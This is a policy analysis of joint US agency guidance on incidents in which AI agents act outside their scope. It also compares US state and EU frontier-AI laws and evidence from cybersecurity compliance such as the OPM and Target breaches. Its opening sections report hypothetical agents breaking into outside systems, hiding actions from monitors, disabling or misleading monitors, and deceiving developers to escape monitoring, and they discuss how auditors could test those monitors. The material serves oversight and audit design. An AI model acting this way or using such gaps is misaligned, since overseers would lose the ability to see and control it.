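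| An agent tries to reach a forbidden system, and a network control blocks it | Near-miss | Possibly |

Prompt injection falls outside the new category because the agencies count an attacker's instruction as an instruction. The two kinds of incident need different responses. After a prompt injection, the developer looks for the attacker and limits what outside text can make the agent do. After a control incident, the developer has to find out why the agent acted as it did and whether other copies are doing the same thing. Staff may not know which kind of incident they have until they have read the logs, so their initial response has to suit both.

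The threshold for a control incident is much lower than in some earlier work. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) concerns failures of oversight that have "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". A lower threshold is more useful for developers, who can learn from small incidents before they have a large one.

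The agencies do not say how serious an action must be to count as "significant". They ask each organisation to set its own severity scores, and they list severity scoring as an area for future work. Until there is a common scale, a company that reports more incidents than another may be more dangerous or may just count more carefully.

### Where the CSF references fit

After most steps, the agencies put the code of a related CSF outcome in brackets. The step on limiting an agent's access cites PR.AA-05, on access permissions, and the step on stopping an agent cites RS.MI-01, on containing incidents. A company that already uses the CSF can look up each code to find which team and controls cover it.

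Eight of the ten steps under practice 1 cite at least one CSF outcome. Step 1.3 has no references. Step 1.6, on a policy for automated responses to defined scenarios, cites only *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, NIST's general guide to incident response by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues. Step 2.3, on channels through which outsiders can report an incident, also cites only that guide. Because the guide is a CSF profile, steps 1.6 and 2.3 still have an indirect link to the framework.

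Step 1.3 is the exception because it calls for developers to give agents instructions that state the scope of the task and any restrictions. Security staff write rules for employees and configure software, but they don't normally tell a program in plain English what it may do and then rely on it to comply. How well this works depends on how reliably the model follows instructions, which a behavioural evaluation would need to test. The instructions also affect what counts as an incident. If a developer tells an agent to finish a task "by any means", it becomes harder to show later that the agent broke into a system without being told to.

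A reference also doesn't mean that a company that meets the CSF outcome has carried out the step. The agencies cite PR.IR-01, on protecting networks from unauthorised access and use, for steps that restrict where an agent can connect and how agents communicate with each other. A company's existing evidence for PR.IR-01 may consist of tests showing that outsiders can't get in. Those tests wouldn't check whether an agent could get out, so an assessor who carried over last year's mark for PR.IR-01 could miss the risk that the October practices address.

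### What an outsider could verify

Step 2.4 calls for partnerships with independent external auditors and evaluators. Johnson reports criticism that Anthropic and OpenAI depend too heavily on a few small organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, instead of established security firms. A thorough audit probably needs both, because incident response firms are better placed to judge whether a network restriction works, and evaluators such as METR whether a model is hiding what it does.

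The agencies name practices without setting pass marks, so the checks in this table are hypothetical.

| Practice | What an outsider could check | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical controls | Whether the restrictions hold under attack | An auditor with access to the test environment |
| 2. Response readiness | Records of drills, and whether the incident channel answers | An auditor for the drills, anyone for the channel |
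| 3. Monitoring | Whether monitors flag forbidden but harmless actions that the auditor has planted | An auditor with access |
| 4. Secure monitors | Whether an agent could disable or mislead a monitor | An auditor with access |
| 5. Evidence | Whether the company can produce full logs of a run the auditor picks | An auditor with access |
| 6. Shutdown | How long an unannounced stop takes | An auditor with access |
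| 7. Containment before resuming | Whether the repair and its test came before the restart | An auditor with dated records |
| 8. Affected parties | Whether and when the company contacted them | The affected parties, if they know of the incident |
| 9. Notice to government | Whether and when a report arrived | The agency that received it |
| 10. Public information | What the company published | Anyone |

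Practices 3 and 6 would be the easiest to turn into outcome criteria, because an auditor can count detections and time a shutdown. Suppose an auditor planted 60 forbidden actions and the monitors flagged all of them. By the rule of three, the monitors could still be missing up to about 5% of such actions, so if agents took 1,000 in a year, up to about 50 could go unnoticed. The number could be higher if real agents concealed their actions better than the auditor did.

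Monitoring deserves this attention partly because developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch and restrain models under test, according to Chris Painter, METR's president. He told Congress in October that they do so because people can't read that much data (Johnson also reports this). An auditor would therefore want human reviewers to check a random sample of the runs that the AI monitors had passed. The agencies also want humans involved in testing the controls. They advise using AI systems for that work only where an action outside the agreed scope couldn't harm critical systems, since an AI tester can itself cause an incident.

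Practice 7 depends on a decision as well as a test. According to Johnson, the agencies want executives to be personally involved in pausing and restarting work, after hearing about the risks. An outsider could check who approved a restart, when, and what information that person had. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, says structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, which would give outsiders more to examine. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that an aspiration, but even a weak written argument gives an auditor specific claims to test.

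### Reports to victims, government and the public

Outsiders can only partly verify the three reporting practices, even though these practices leave evidence outside the company. A reader of a public report can confirm that the company disclosed the incidents in it, but not that there were no others. A company can leave some out by accident, as Anthropic did when its search of test transcripts missed a set that contained a fourth incident.

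Two teams can estimate the number of missing incidents by searching the same logs independently. Suppose one team finds 12 incidents, the other finds 10, and 4 appear on both lists. The second team found a third of the first team's incidents (4 of 12). If it also found a third of all incidents, there are about 30 in total. The teams found 18 different incidents between them, so about 12 are probably still missing. The true number could be larger, because both teams may overlook the same well-hidden incidents. Both teams would need full access to the logs, which the public doesn't have, so the public can't use this method to check how reliable public reporting is.

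Notice to the government is voluntary under practice 9. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the separate federal rule on reporting cyber incidents was still awaiting White House review on 10 November. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The agencies did include victims in practice 8 and in the reporting channels of step 2.3. But a small company hacked by an AI agent may not know which developer to contact, and it can't make a developer follow voluntary advice.

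### Gaps that practitioners named

More than 400 people from government, industry, academia and elsewhere attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. The resulting report, IR 8621, covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the main areas for future work:

- updating NIST's incident response guidelines, including the guide that the October practices cite
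- exploring new resources to help model developers prepare
- monitoring systems and collecting evidence
- sharing information about incidents
- clarifying who is responsible for what among developers, deployers and users

The October practices cover much of the second, third and fourth items for developers. They rely on a general guide that NIST expects to revise, so some of their references may change.

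Other practitioners describe a lack of preparation. In-Q-Tel (2026), a nonprofit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, says few organisations are ready to respond to AI failures. Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*, a lawyer's column from October, says few have updated their response plans for AI. These are impressions from people who advise on the subject rather than survey results, but they agree with each other and with the workshop's list.

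Saul (2026), who runs an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, recommends that organisations list the accounts and keys their AI systems use, map where the systems' data goes, and write down how the systems fail. They should also decide in advance what they can isolate without stopping the rest of their business. This is hard to decide well during an incident, when shutting down the wrong system could cut off customers and waiting could let an agent do more damage.

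Unclear responsibility may be the hardest gap to close. Suppose a developer hires an outside evaluator to test an agent on a third company's servers, and the agent breaks into a hospital's computer systems. The developer knows the model, the evaluator wrote the instructions, and the server company may hold the logs. Under the October practices, both the developer and the evaluator should collect evidence and contact the hospital. Unless they have agreed beforehand how to divide these tasks, each may assume the other has contacted the hospital.

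The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is working on the same period of development. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published four days before the American practices, says that risks now emerge during development. AISI hopes to establish best practice with developers that could later inform formal technical standards, but does not want to impose requirements on them.

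## Laws that make following the frameworks a duty or a defence

NIST's guidance is voluntary, but a legislature can attach legal consequences to it. Texas offers a defence to some companies that follow it, and Colorado planned to do the same. California, New York and Illinois instead require large developers to publish their own safety frameworks, explain how they use recognised standards, and follow the frameworks they publish.

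| Law | Operative words on outside standards or audits | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas HB 149 | A defendant "substantially complies" with NIST's Generative AI Profile | In force since January 2026 |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | A company is "otherwise in compliance" with the AI RMF and an international standard | Repealed before its duties began |
| California SB 53 | A framework "describes how" the developer approaches incorporating standards | In force since January 2026 |
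| New York RAISE Act | A framework "describes in detail" how the developer handles this | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California, plus an audit of whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law | Framework and audit duties begin in January 2028 |

### Defences in Texas and Colorado

Ferraro and Saber (2025) point out in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation* that the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* prohibits only a few intentional harms. For example, nobody may develop or deploy an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage self-harm or crime. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these bans.

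A company isn't liable if it discovers its own violation through feedback, through testing such as red teaming, by following a state agency's guidelines, or through an internal review. A company that relies on an internal review must also substantially comply with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework.

Lawyers have read this clause differently. Greenberg Traurig's *TRAIGA* lists compliance with NIST's framework as a separate defence, which would protect a company even if somebody else discovered the violation. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* treats compliance as a condition of the defence for violations that the company finds itself. The statute supports the second reading, because the NIST clause is part of the item on internal reviews.

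Colorado's defence, in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), was stricter. A company had to prove to the attorney general that it had discovered and cured the violation, and that it complied with both the latest AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, or with an equivalent framework. The law concerned discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending, so it had little to do with cyberattacks or loss of control. Companies that used such systems could also cite a programme consistent with the AI RMF as evidence of reasonable care, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

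No company had the chance to use the Colorado defence. The legislature had postponed the law's main duties from February to June 2026. xAI sued to overturn the law, and the federal government joined the case (Taft, *Colorado Act Legislation*). A federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's challenge delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

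Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* notes that the new law has no defence based on a risk framework and no duty to run a risk-management programme. Instead, until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if a fix is possible, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). This right to cure rewards a company for fixing the problem, whether or not it has followed any framework.

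### A hypothetical developer in Texas

Suppose a frontier developer sells a companion chatbot in Texas. A product team deliberately trains it to dare users to hurt themselves, in order to keep them talking longer. The developer discovers this in an internal review in March, and a parent complains to the attorney general in April.

The attorney general can demand documents, including the metrics the developer uses and the limitations it knows about. If these show a violation, the attorney general must notify the developer and wait 60 days. The developer can resolve the violation in that time by removing the behaviour, documenting the fix and changing its policies. So for most violations, nobody would need to ask whether the developer had followed NIST's profile.

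If a user has already been injured and a court decides that the violation can't be cured, the penalty is between $80,000 and $200,000. If the developer argues in its defence that its own review found the problem, it also has to show substantial compliance with the profile.

The statute doesn't define "substantially complies", and the profile has no pass mark. This example assumes for simplicity that the profile contains exactly 200 suggested actions and that the developer has completed 160 of them, including five of the 25 that bear on dangerous content. A court could read the phrase in several ways.

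| Possible reading | The developer's evidence | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| It completed most of the actions | 160 of 200 | Passes |
| It completed most of the actions for the relevant risk | 5 of 25 | Fails |
| It chose its actions sensibly | A memo explaining why it left out 40 | Depends on the reasons |
| Its actions controlled the risk | A chatbot that encouraged self-harm | Fails |

The third reading is closest to NIST's intentions, because NIST lets organisations choose what suits them. But it favours developers with good lawyers, who can write a plausible justification for almost any omission. The fourth is closest to an outcome criterion, but it would make the defence nearly worthless. The defence only comes up after a violation, so a court that treated every violation as proof of poor compliance would never accept it. The second reading is probably the best available, because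 it at least requires the developer to show that it worked on the risk that caused the harm.

The attorney general would be the first to judge whether a developer had followed NIST's profile, when deciding whether to sue. A court would then decide, probably with expert witnesses on both sides, because NIST doesn't certify that anyone has followed the profile. Unlike Colorado's law, the Texas statute doesn't specify who has to prove compliance. A developer could try to avoid this dispute by choosing another recognised framework. ISO/IEC 42001 is attractive because outside auditors can certify a company against it, although they certify its management system and not the chatbot.

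The developer may not need the profile. If its red team, rather than its internal review, had found the problem, it could use the defence without showing that it had followed any framework. The clause also doesn't expressly require a company to fix what it finds. Read literally, it could protect a developer that discovered the dares in March and did nothing until the parent complained. A court might well reject that reading, but Colorado's wording, "discovers and cures", ruled it out.

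The defence also has little to do with the risks that worry evaluators of frontier models. If weak safeguards let a customer use a model to attack a hospital, the developer almost certainly didn't intend the attack, so it hasn't broken the Texas law and doesn't need the defence.

### What happens when NIST changes its text

The Texas defence depends on the "most recent version" of the profile, so NIST can change the standard for the defence by publishing a new version, without a vote in Texas. The White House has already told NIST to remove several subjects from the AI RMF. If NIST removed those subjects from the profile, a Texas company could stop work on them and keep its defence. A new version that added 50 actions on AI agents might put the company out of compliance as soon as it was published.

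The statute gives companies no grace period to adopt a new version of the profile. It also doesn't make clear which version counts if NIST publishes a new one between the violation and the trial. It would be fairer to use the version that applied when the company acted, but the company might prefer a less demanding later one. A new title could also cause a dispute, because the statute quotes the profile's full name and federal agencies are replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". A court would probably treat a renamed profile as the same document.

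Ohio's Data Protection Act, a 2018 cybersecurity law, deals with this better. When the publisher of a recognised security framework issues a final revision, companies have one year to conform to it. A legislature could also name a dated version, such as NIST's July 2024 profile, and amend the law to adopt later ones. That would give companies more certainty, but for AI a dated version would soon be out of date. The 2024 profile already contains little on agents and nothing on loss of control.

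### Publishing a framework and keeping to it

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, doesn't depend on a particular NIST document. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Its main duties apply to developers of such models with annual revenues above $500 million.

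These developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside assessment and the security of unreleased model weights.

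One of the ten is how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The AI RMF is an obvious candidate, but the law doesn't name it or require anyone to adopt it. The Governor of California (2025) summarised this duty as describing how the company "has incorporated" standards, which implies a stronger requirement than the statute contains. A developer could probably comply by explaining that it uses the AI RMF for governance and finds existing standards unsuitable for everything else.

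The law is stronger where it makes a developer's own promises legally binding. A developer that fails to follow its own framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can bring a case. Companies that signed CISA's pledge risked just their reputations if they broke it.

Unfortunately, this also makes a specific promise riskier than a vague one. Suppose one developer commits to releasing a model only if fewer than 1% of jailbreak attempts succeed. If it measures 1.4% and releases the model anyway, it has broken the law. Another developer that promises to "consider" its jailbreak results, measures 40%, and releases its model has probably complied if it did consider them. Even the best of the twelve frameworks that SaferAI graded in 2025 earned only about a third of the marks, and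 the law doesn't set a minimum.

Developers can also change their frameworks, but they have to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The first developer could therefore raise its limit to 2% shortly before the release. Reporters and rivals would see the change and could ask about it, which has some value, but the attorney general would have no violation of the framework to act on.

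The maximum penalty of $1 million is small for these companies. It is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at the revenue threshold and a much smaller share for the largest. A court could find several violations, but a developer that expected to earn much more from an early release might still regard the penalty as an ordinary cost.

The computing threshold may be a bigger weakness. Developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing, so a model can reach the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and each year after, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

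### New York's narrower final law

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in 2025. It would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban is much closer to an outcome criterion than anything in California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to change it. She argued that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

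The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced most of the RAISE Act's text with California's. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* omits the ban on unreasonably risky deployment. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the amendments also removed a duty to use outside auditors. Maximum penalties fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

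Hochul had a point about specificity, since a developer can't easily predict what a court will consider unreasonable. But the legislature could have addressed this by defining a threshold or letting a regulator set one. The final law instead leaves developers to set their own thresholds.

New York's law kept some advantages over California's. Developers have to describe their practices "in detail", and an office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the law, and those rules could specify how much detail about standards is enough. A large developer will also need a current disclosure statement, identifying its owners and contacts, on file with the office before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state.

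All three states require developers to report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, whereas NIST, the NSA and CISA only recommend notifying the government. But the states define an incident much more narrowly than the agencies do. Their definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, or a model that raises catastrophic risk by deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. If an agent broke into another company's server during a test and hurt nobody, the developer probably wouldn't have to report it under these laws.

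### Illinois and the first compulsory audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

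The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor gets whatever material is reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer then has 30 days to publish the auditor's report with appropriate redactions.

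These are better terms than METR had in its early reviews, when Anthropic could veto or edit what METR wrote. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient.

The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law's framework and transparency duties. Texas law uses nearly the same phrase, but it is easier to apply here because the auditor can compare the developer's conduct with specific written promises. For example, if a framework requires executives to review every dangerous-capability result before a release, the auditor can check the dates. If it requires only "appropriate" reviews, the auditor has much less to check. The auditor can recommend better compliance procedures but has no power to reject a weak framework.

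A bad audit report goes to the attorney general but carries no automatic penalty. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Skipping the audit can bring the same penalties.

Illinois also lets a developer satisfy the whole state law by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent. The federal document must include incident reporting and independent audits at least as strict as the state's. Neither the AI RMF nor the October practices would qualify, because they require no audits. California's similar clause covers only incident reporting.

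Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have together created a de facto national standard, since developers will offer their models in all of them. Federal action could make that standard short-lived. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that sought to limit state AI laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) reports that when Newsom signed SB 53, he said California would need to align its rules with any national standards that were at least as protective.

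### The EU's criteria for frontier models

The European Union designed its criteria specifically for general-purpose models. Its AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk" and presumes that a model has such risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Developers can use the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet these duties. Its Safety and Security chapter has ten commitments.

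The chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For a model that can attack networks, a signatory would have to work through roughly these steps:

1. Define measurable tiers of cyber risk and justify which of them it considers acceptable.
2. Test the model, normally with independent outside evaluators as well as its own staff.
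3. Add safeguards, and protect the weights against thieves and insiders.
4. Decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with a margin for error, and hold back the model if it isn't.
5. Send the EU's AI Office a report that explains the decision, normally before release.

The signatory still proposes its own limit, as it would under the AI RMF, but it has to defend that limit to a regulator that can ask for more information, run its own evaluation of the model and order changes. Under the chapter, a signatory also commits not to proceed when the risk is unacceptable, whereas Manage 1.1 of the AI RMF only requires a decision on whether to proceed.

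Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a developer signs. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A developer that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies with the Act. The AI Office can still find that a signatory has broken the law.

The duties began to apply in August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines on 2 August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York.

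The Commission has had these powers for only four months, so it's too early to tell how strictly it will use them. A cautious regulator could accept weak limits from developers, and good criteria would then lead only to more paperwork.

### Do legal defences make companies safer?

Supporters of legal defences argue that such defences encourage companies to invest in managing risk without forcing them all to use one method. A defence can also encourage a company to look for problems, because its lawyers may otherwise worry that a thorough internal review will produce evidence against it. Good practice could then spread as companies that follow a framework start to expect their suppliers to follow it too.

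Opponents reply that a defence rewards documentation and may leave victims with nothing, because a company could defeat a claim by showing that it followed a framework, even if it did the work badly. This objection is especially strong for the AI RMF and its profile, because a company can carry out many of their recommendations by writing something down.

Cybersecurity has provided a longer trial of the idea. Under Ohio's 2018 law, a company with a written security programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, has a defence against tort claims that poor security caused a data breach. Several other states have passed laws with similar aims, but with different limits:

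- *Utah* (2021) denies the defence to a company that knew about a threat, failed to act on it in reasonable time and suffered a breach as a result.
- *Connecticut* (2021) protects companies only from punitive damages, so victims can still recover their losses.
- *Texas* (2025) gives similar protection to businesses with fewer than 250 employees, and asks less of the smallest ones.

Florida's legislature passed a broader version in 2024, but Governor Ron DeSantis vetoed it. He objected that it would encourage companies to do the minimum to protect people's data.

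There is little evidence on whether these laws have reduced breaches. Other states have copied Ohio's, but that shows only that the idea is popular with legislators. Courts have rarely had to decide what "reasonably conforms" means, partly because companies settle so many data breach cases. Comparing breach numbers in Ohio and its neighbours could mislead, because a company that improves its monitoring may discover and report more breaches. A better study would compare similar companies' insurance claims before and after the law, though many companies operate in several states and face different rules in each.

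Without better evidence, the liability a defence removes is a useful guide to how much it changes behaviour. If a developer saw a 5% annual chance of paying Texas's top penalty of $200,000 for a single violation, the defence would be worth at most $10,000 a year to it, which wouldn't pay for one safety engineer. A defence against the same chance of a $50 million data breach settlement would be worth up to $2.5 million a year, which could pay for a serious security programme. An Ohio-style defence might therefore change what companies do about data breaches, while the Texas AI defence probably changes very little at a frontier developer.

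A stronger AI liability law would make a defence more valuable, but also more dangerous if the defence set no minimum standard. A legislature could reduce that danger by borrowing the best features of existing laws. It could require a company to fix the problems it finds, as Colorado did, and deny protection to one that ignored a known hazard, as Utah does. It could also follow Connecticut and limit only punitive damages, so that a developer would still have a reason to follow the framework but would have to compensate the people it harmed.

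## What compliance with security checklists has achieved

A legal defence for companies that follow a security framework makes sense only if following one makes them more secure. Cybersecurity has a much longer record on this than AI does. US agencies have had to meet a federal security law since 2002, and shops that take card payments have had an industry standard since 2004. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) was failing its audits when it was breached, and the retailer Target's certificate covered only part of its network, though critics often cite both breaches as proof that compliance doesn't work.

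### OPM failed its audits before the breach

The Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA), which Congress updated in 2014, requires an annual audit of each agency's security. The White House budget office also requires every federal system to be authorised, which means that staff assess it against security standards and an official then approves it for use.

In 2015, OPM, the government's personnel agency, admitted that hackers had exposed the personal information of 21.5 million current, former and prospective federal employees, according to CU Times' *OPM Struggles With Security Compliance* (2015). Its auditors had found serious problems the year before. In *Statement of Michael R. Esser* (2015), Esser told Congress that 11 of OPM's 47 major systems had no valid authorisation. Two of the 11 hosted over 65% of the systems that OPM ran itself, and two more belonged to the office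 in charge of background investigations. The auditors had recommended that OPM's director consider shutting down the unauthorised systems, but OPM shut none of them down, and their owners faced no consequences.

The OPM breach is evidence that failing a security check changes little when failure has no consequences. It doesn't show that compliance fails to protect an agency, because OPM wasn't compliant.

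Esser's testimony also has examples of answers that would have looked good on a form.

| What OPM could truthfully report | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| It ran regular vulnerability scans on its servers | Some scans lacked the credentials to work properly, and some servers had no scans |
| It had a tool for spotting signs of an attack | Only 80% of major systems sent data to it |
| Over 95% of workstations required a smart card to reach the network | None of the 47 major applications required one |

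After the breach, OPM's authorisations became even less reliable. In April 2015, its chief information officer extended every authorisation that had expired or would expire by September 2016, according to an audit passage quoted by beSpacific. OPM had paused new assessments while it modernised its network, so the extensions rested on little or no new evidence. The auditors did not accept them, and the OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit FY 2015* (2015) reported that up to 23 major systems lacked a valid authorisation.

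OPM later rushed through new assessments in an "authorization sprint". According to GovCon Wire's *2 Years After Massive Data Breach, OPM Still Has IT Vulnerabilities* (2017), the inspector general found that the assessors hadn't had enough accurate information to make valid decisions, and that tests of the agency's networks had probably missed vulnerabilities. An authorization based on a poor assessment hides the problem from outsiders, who could at least tell from a missing authorization that nobody had checked the system.

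### What Target's certificate covered

Card companies require shops to meet the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard. Target's finance chief, John Mulligan, testified in 2014 that the company had been certified in September 2013 as meeting about 300 requirements (*Testimony of John Mulligan*). Intruders got in on 12 November 2013. They stole about 40 million card numbers, along with personal information on up to 70 million customers. Target later reported costs of $248 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches*.

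The assessor had examined only "the portion of our network that handles payment card information", as Target told investors. The intruders came in through another part. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), which relies on press and expert accounts, staff describe the likely route:

1. The attackers stole a password from a refrigeration contractor that used Target's network for billing and project management.
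2. They used it to enter the outer part of the network. The card standard required a second proof of identity for remote access to payment systems, but the billing system wasn't one of them.
3. They moved from there to the cash registers, which suggests that Target hadn't properly separated the two parts of its network.
4. They installed software to copy card numbers and send them out.

Target's security software detected some of this and raised urgent alerts on 30 November and around 2 December, when the stolen data began to leave the network. Staff didn't act on the alerts, and they hadn't allowed the software to delete what it found. Target logged over a billion events on an average day, which its tools narrowed to a few hundred for staff to review. Target could truthfully have told an assessor that it had intrusion detection.

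Defenders of the standard can reply that Target may not have been compliant in November, even though it was certified in September. For example, the attackers may have used a default account, which the standard requires companies to remove or change. A Visa executive defended the standard similarly in 2009 by saying that no company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach.

This defence makes the standard almost impossible to test. Suppose a company meets each of 300 requirements on 99% of days, and the lapses are independent. The chance that it meets all of them on a given day is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Investigators would therefore find a violation at almost any company they examined closely, whether or not it had suffered a breach.

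### Cyber Essentials and its insurance figures

The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme uses a much shorter checklist of five controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user access, protection against malware, and prompt security updates. According to the NCSC's *Cyber Essentials*, British intelligence staff chose these controls after investigating attacks on several large organisations and finding that at least one of the five would have stopped each attack. The scheme is explicitly designed to counter attacks from the internet that use publicly known tools. Focusing on a specific attacker made it easier to reject controls that would have added cost without much protection.

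At the basic level of Cyber Essentials, an organisation answers a questionnaire, a board member signs it, and an assessor reviews the answers. The higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent tests of the organisation's systems. Both certificates last a year.

The best-known evidence for Cyber Essentials comes from insurance claims. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) cites 2022 data in which certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified holders of the same policy. The UK government now uses a figure of 92%, which *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a minister's speech, presents as proof that the scheme improves security.

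A lower claim rate among certified companies doesn't prove that certification works, because careful companies are probably more likely to get certified and would have fewer incidents anyway. Suppose certification has no effect, and careful companies make claims at a rate of 1% a year while careless ones do so at 5%. If 90% of certified companies are careful but only 20% of the others are, the certified group will claim at 1.4% and the uncertified group at 4.2%. The government could then truthfully report that certified companies make claims at a 67% lower rate, even though certification made no difference.

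A gap of 92% is harder to explain this way. Even if every careful company got certified and no careless one did, careless companies would have to claim 12.5 times as often as careful ones. But the two groups may differ in how they use their insurance. Certified organisations with a turnover under £20 million can get £25,000 of cover free. If the claims data include that cover, some holders may have forgotten they had it or not bothered to claim for a small loss, while companies that paid for the same policy may have expected to need it. The NCSC's brochure also doesn't give the number of claims, so readers can't tell how much of the gap could be chance.

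For its own research, Pye Tait surveyed 606 current and former users and 516 organisations that had never been certified. Some 82% of users were confident that the controls protected them against common threats, but confidence is weak evidence of security. Users also rated how fully they would have adopted each control without the scheme, and the averages ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. If they were right, certification added little to what they would have done anyway. Pye Tait warns that users may have overestimated their diligence, and that it did not select the two groups to be similar.

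In a written answer from December 2025, a minister admitted that the government doesn't hold data on whether certified organisations have reported incidents (Narayan, 2025, in *Cybercrime*). The government could learn more by linking certificates to incident reports.

One case avoids much of the selection problem. St James's Place, a financial company, asked all of its more than 2,800 partner businesses to get Cyber Essentials Plus, so it wasn't only the careful businesses that signed up. It reported about 80% fewer security incidents. It had no comparison group and may have made other improvements at the same time, but this is probably better evidence than the insurance figure.

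A lottery would be better still. The government has paid for 554 small organisations to get support with certification, and it could choose at random among applicants in a future round. If 2% of small organisations made a claim each year and the scheme halved that, the trial would need about 2,300 organisations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The scheme probably works against the simple attacks it was built to stop, though how well is unknown. Low uptake is a bigger limit. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* put the number of certified organisations at just over 31,000 in February 2024, fewer than 1% of those eligible.

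### What insurers have learned about individual controls

Insurers can also compare individual controls, because they know which customers had them and which made claims. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviewed 18 studies of this kind, 11 from industry and seven from academia. To be included, a study had to link security measures at real organisations or on real accounts to actual incidents.

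That requirement excluded the research most favorable to Cyber Essentials, which found that the controls fully or partly dealt with 98.5% of the vulnerabilities that applied to a set of hypothetical companies. The researchers assumed that companies install updates on time, which many don't. They also picked vulnerabilities at random, whereas attackers pick the ones that work best.

Marsh McLennan, an insurance broker and consultancy, produced one of the most detailed studies in the review by matching its claims records with clients' answers to questionnaires about their own security. Woods and Seymour list these results, in which a higher number means a larger reduction in claims.

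| Control | Strength of the link with fewer claims |
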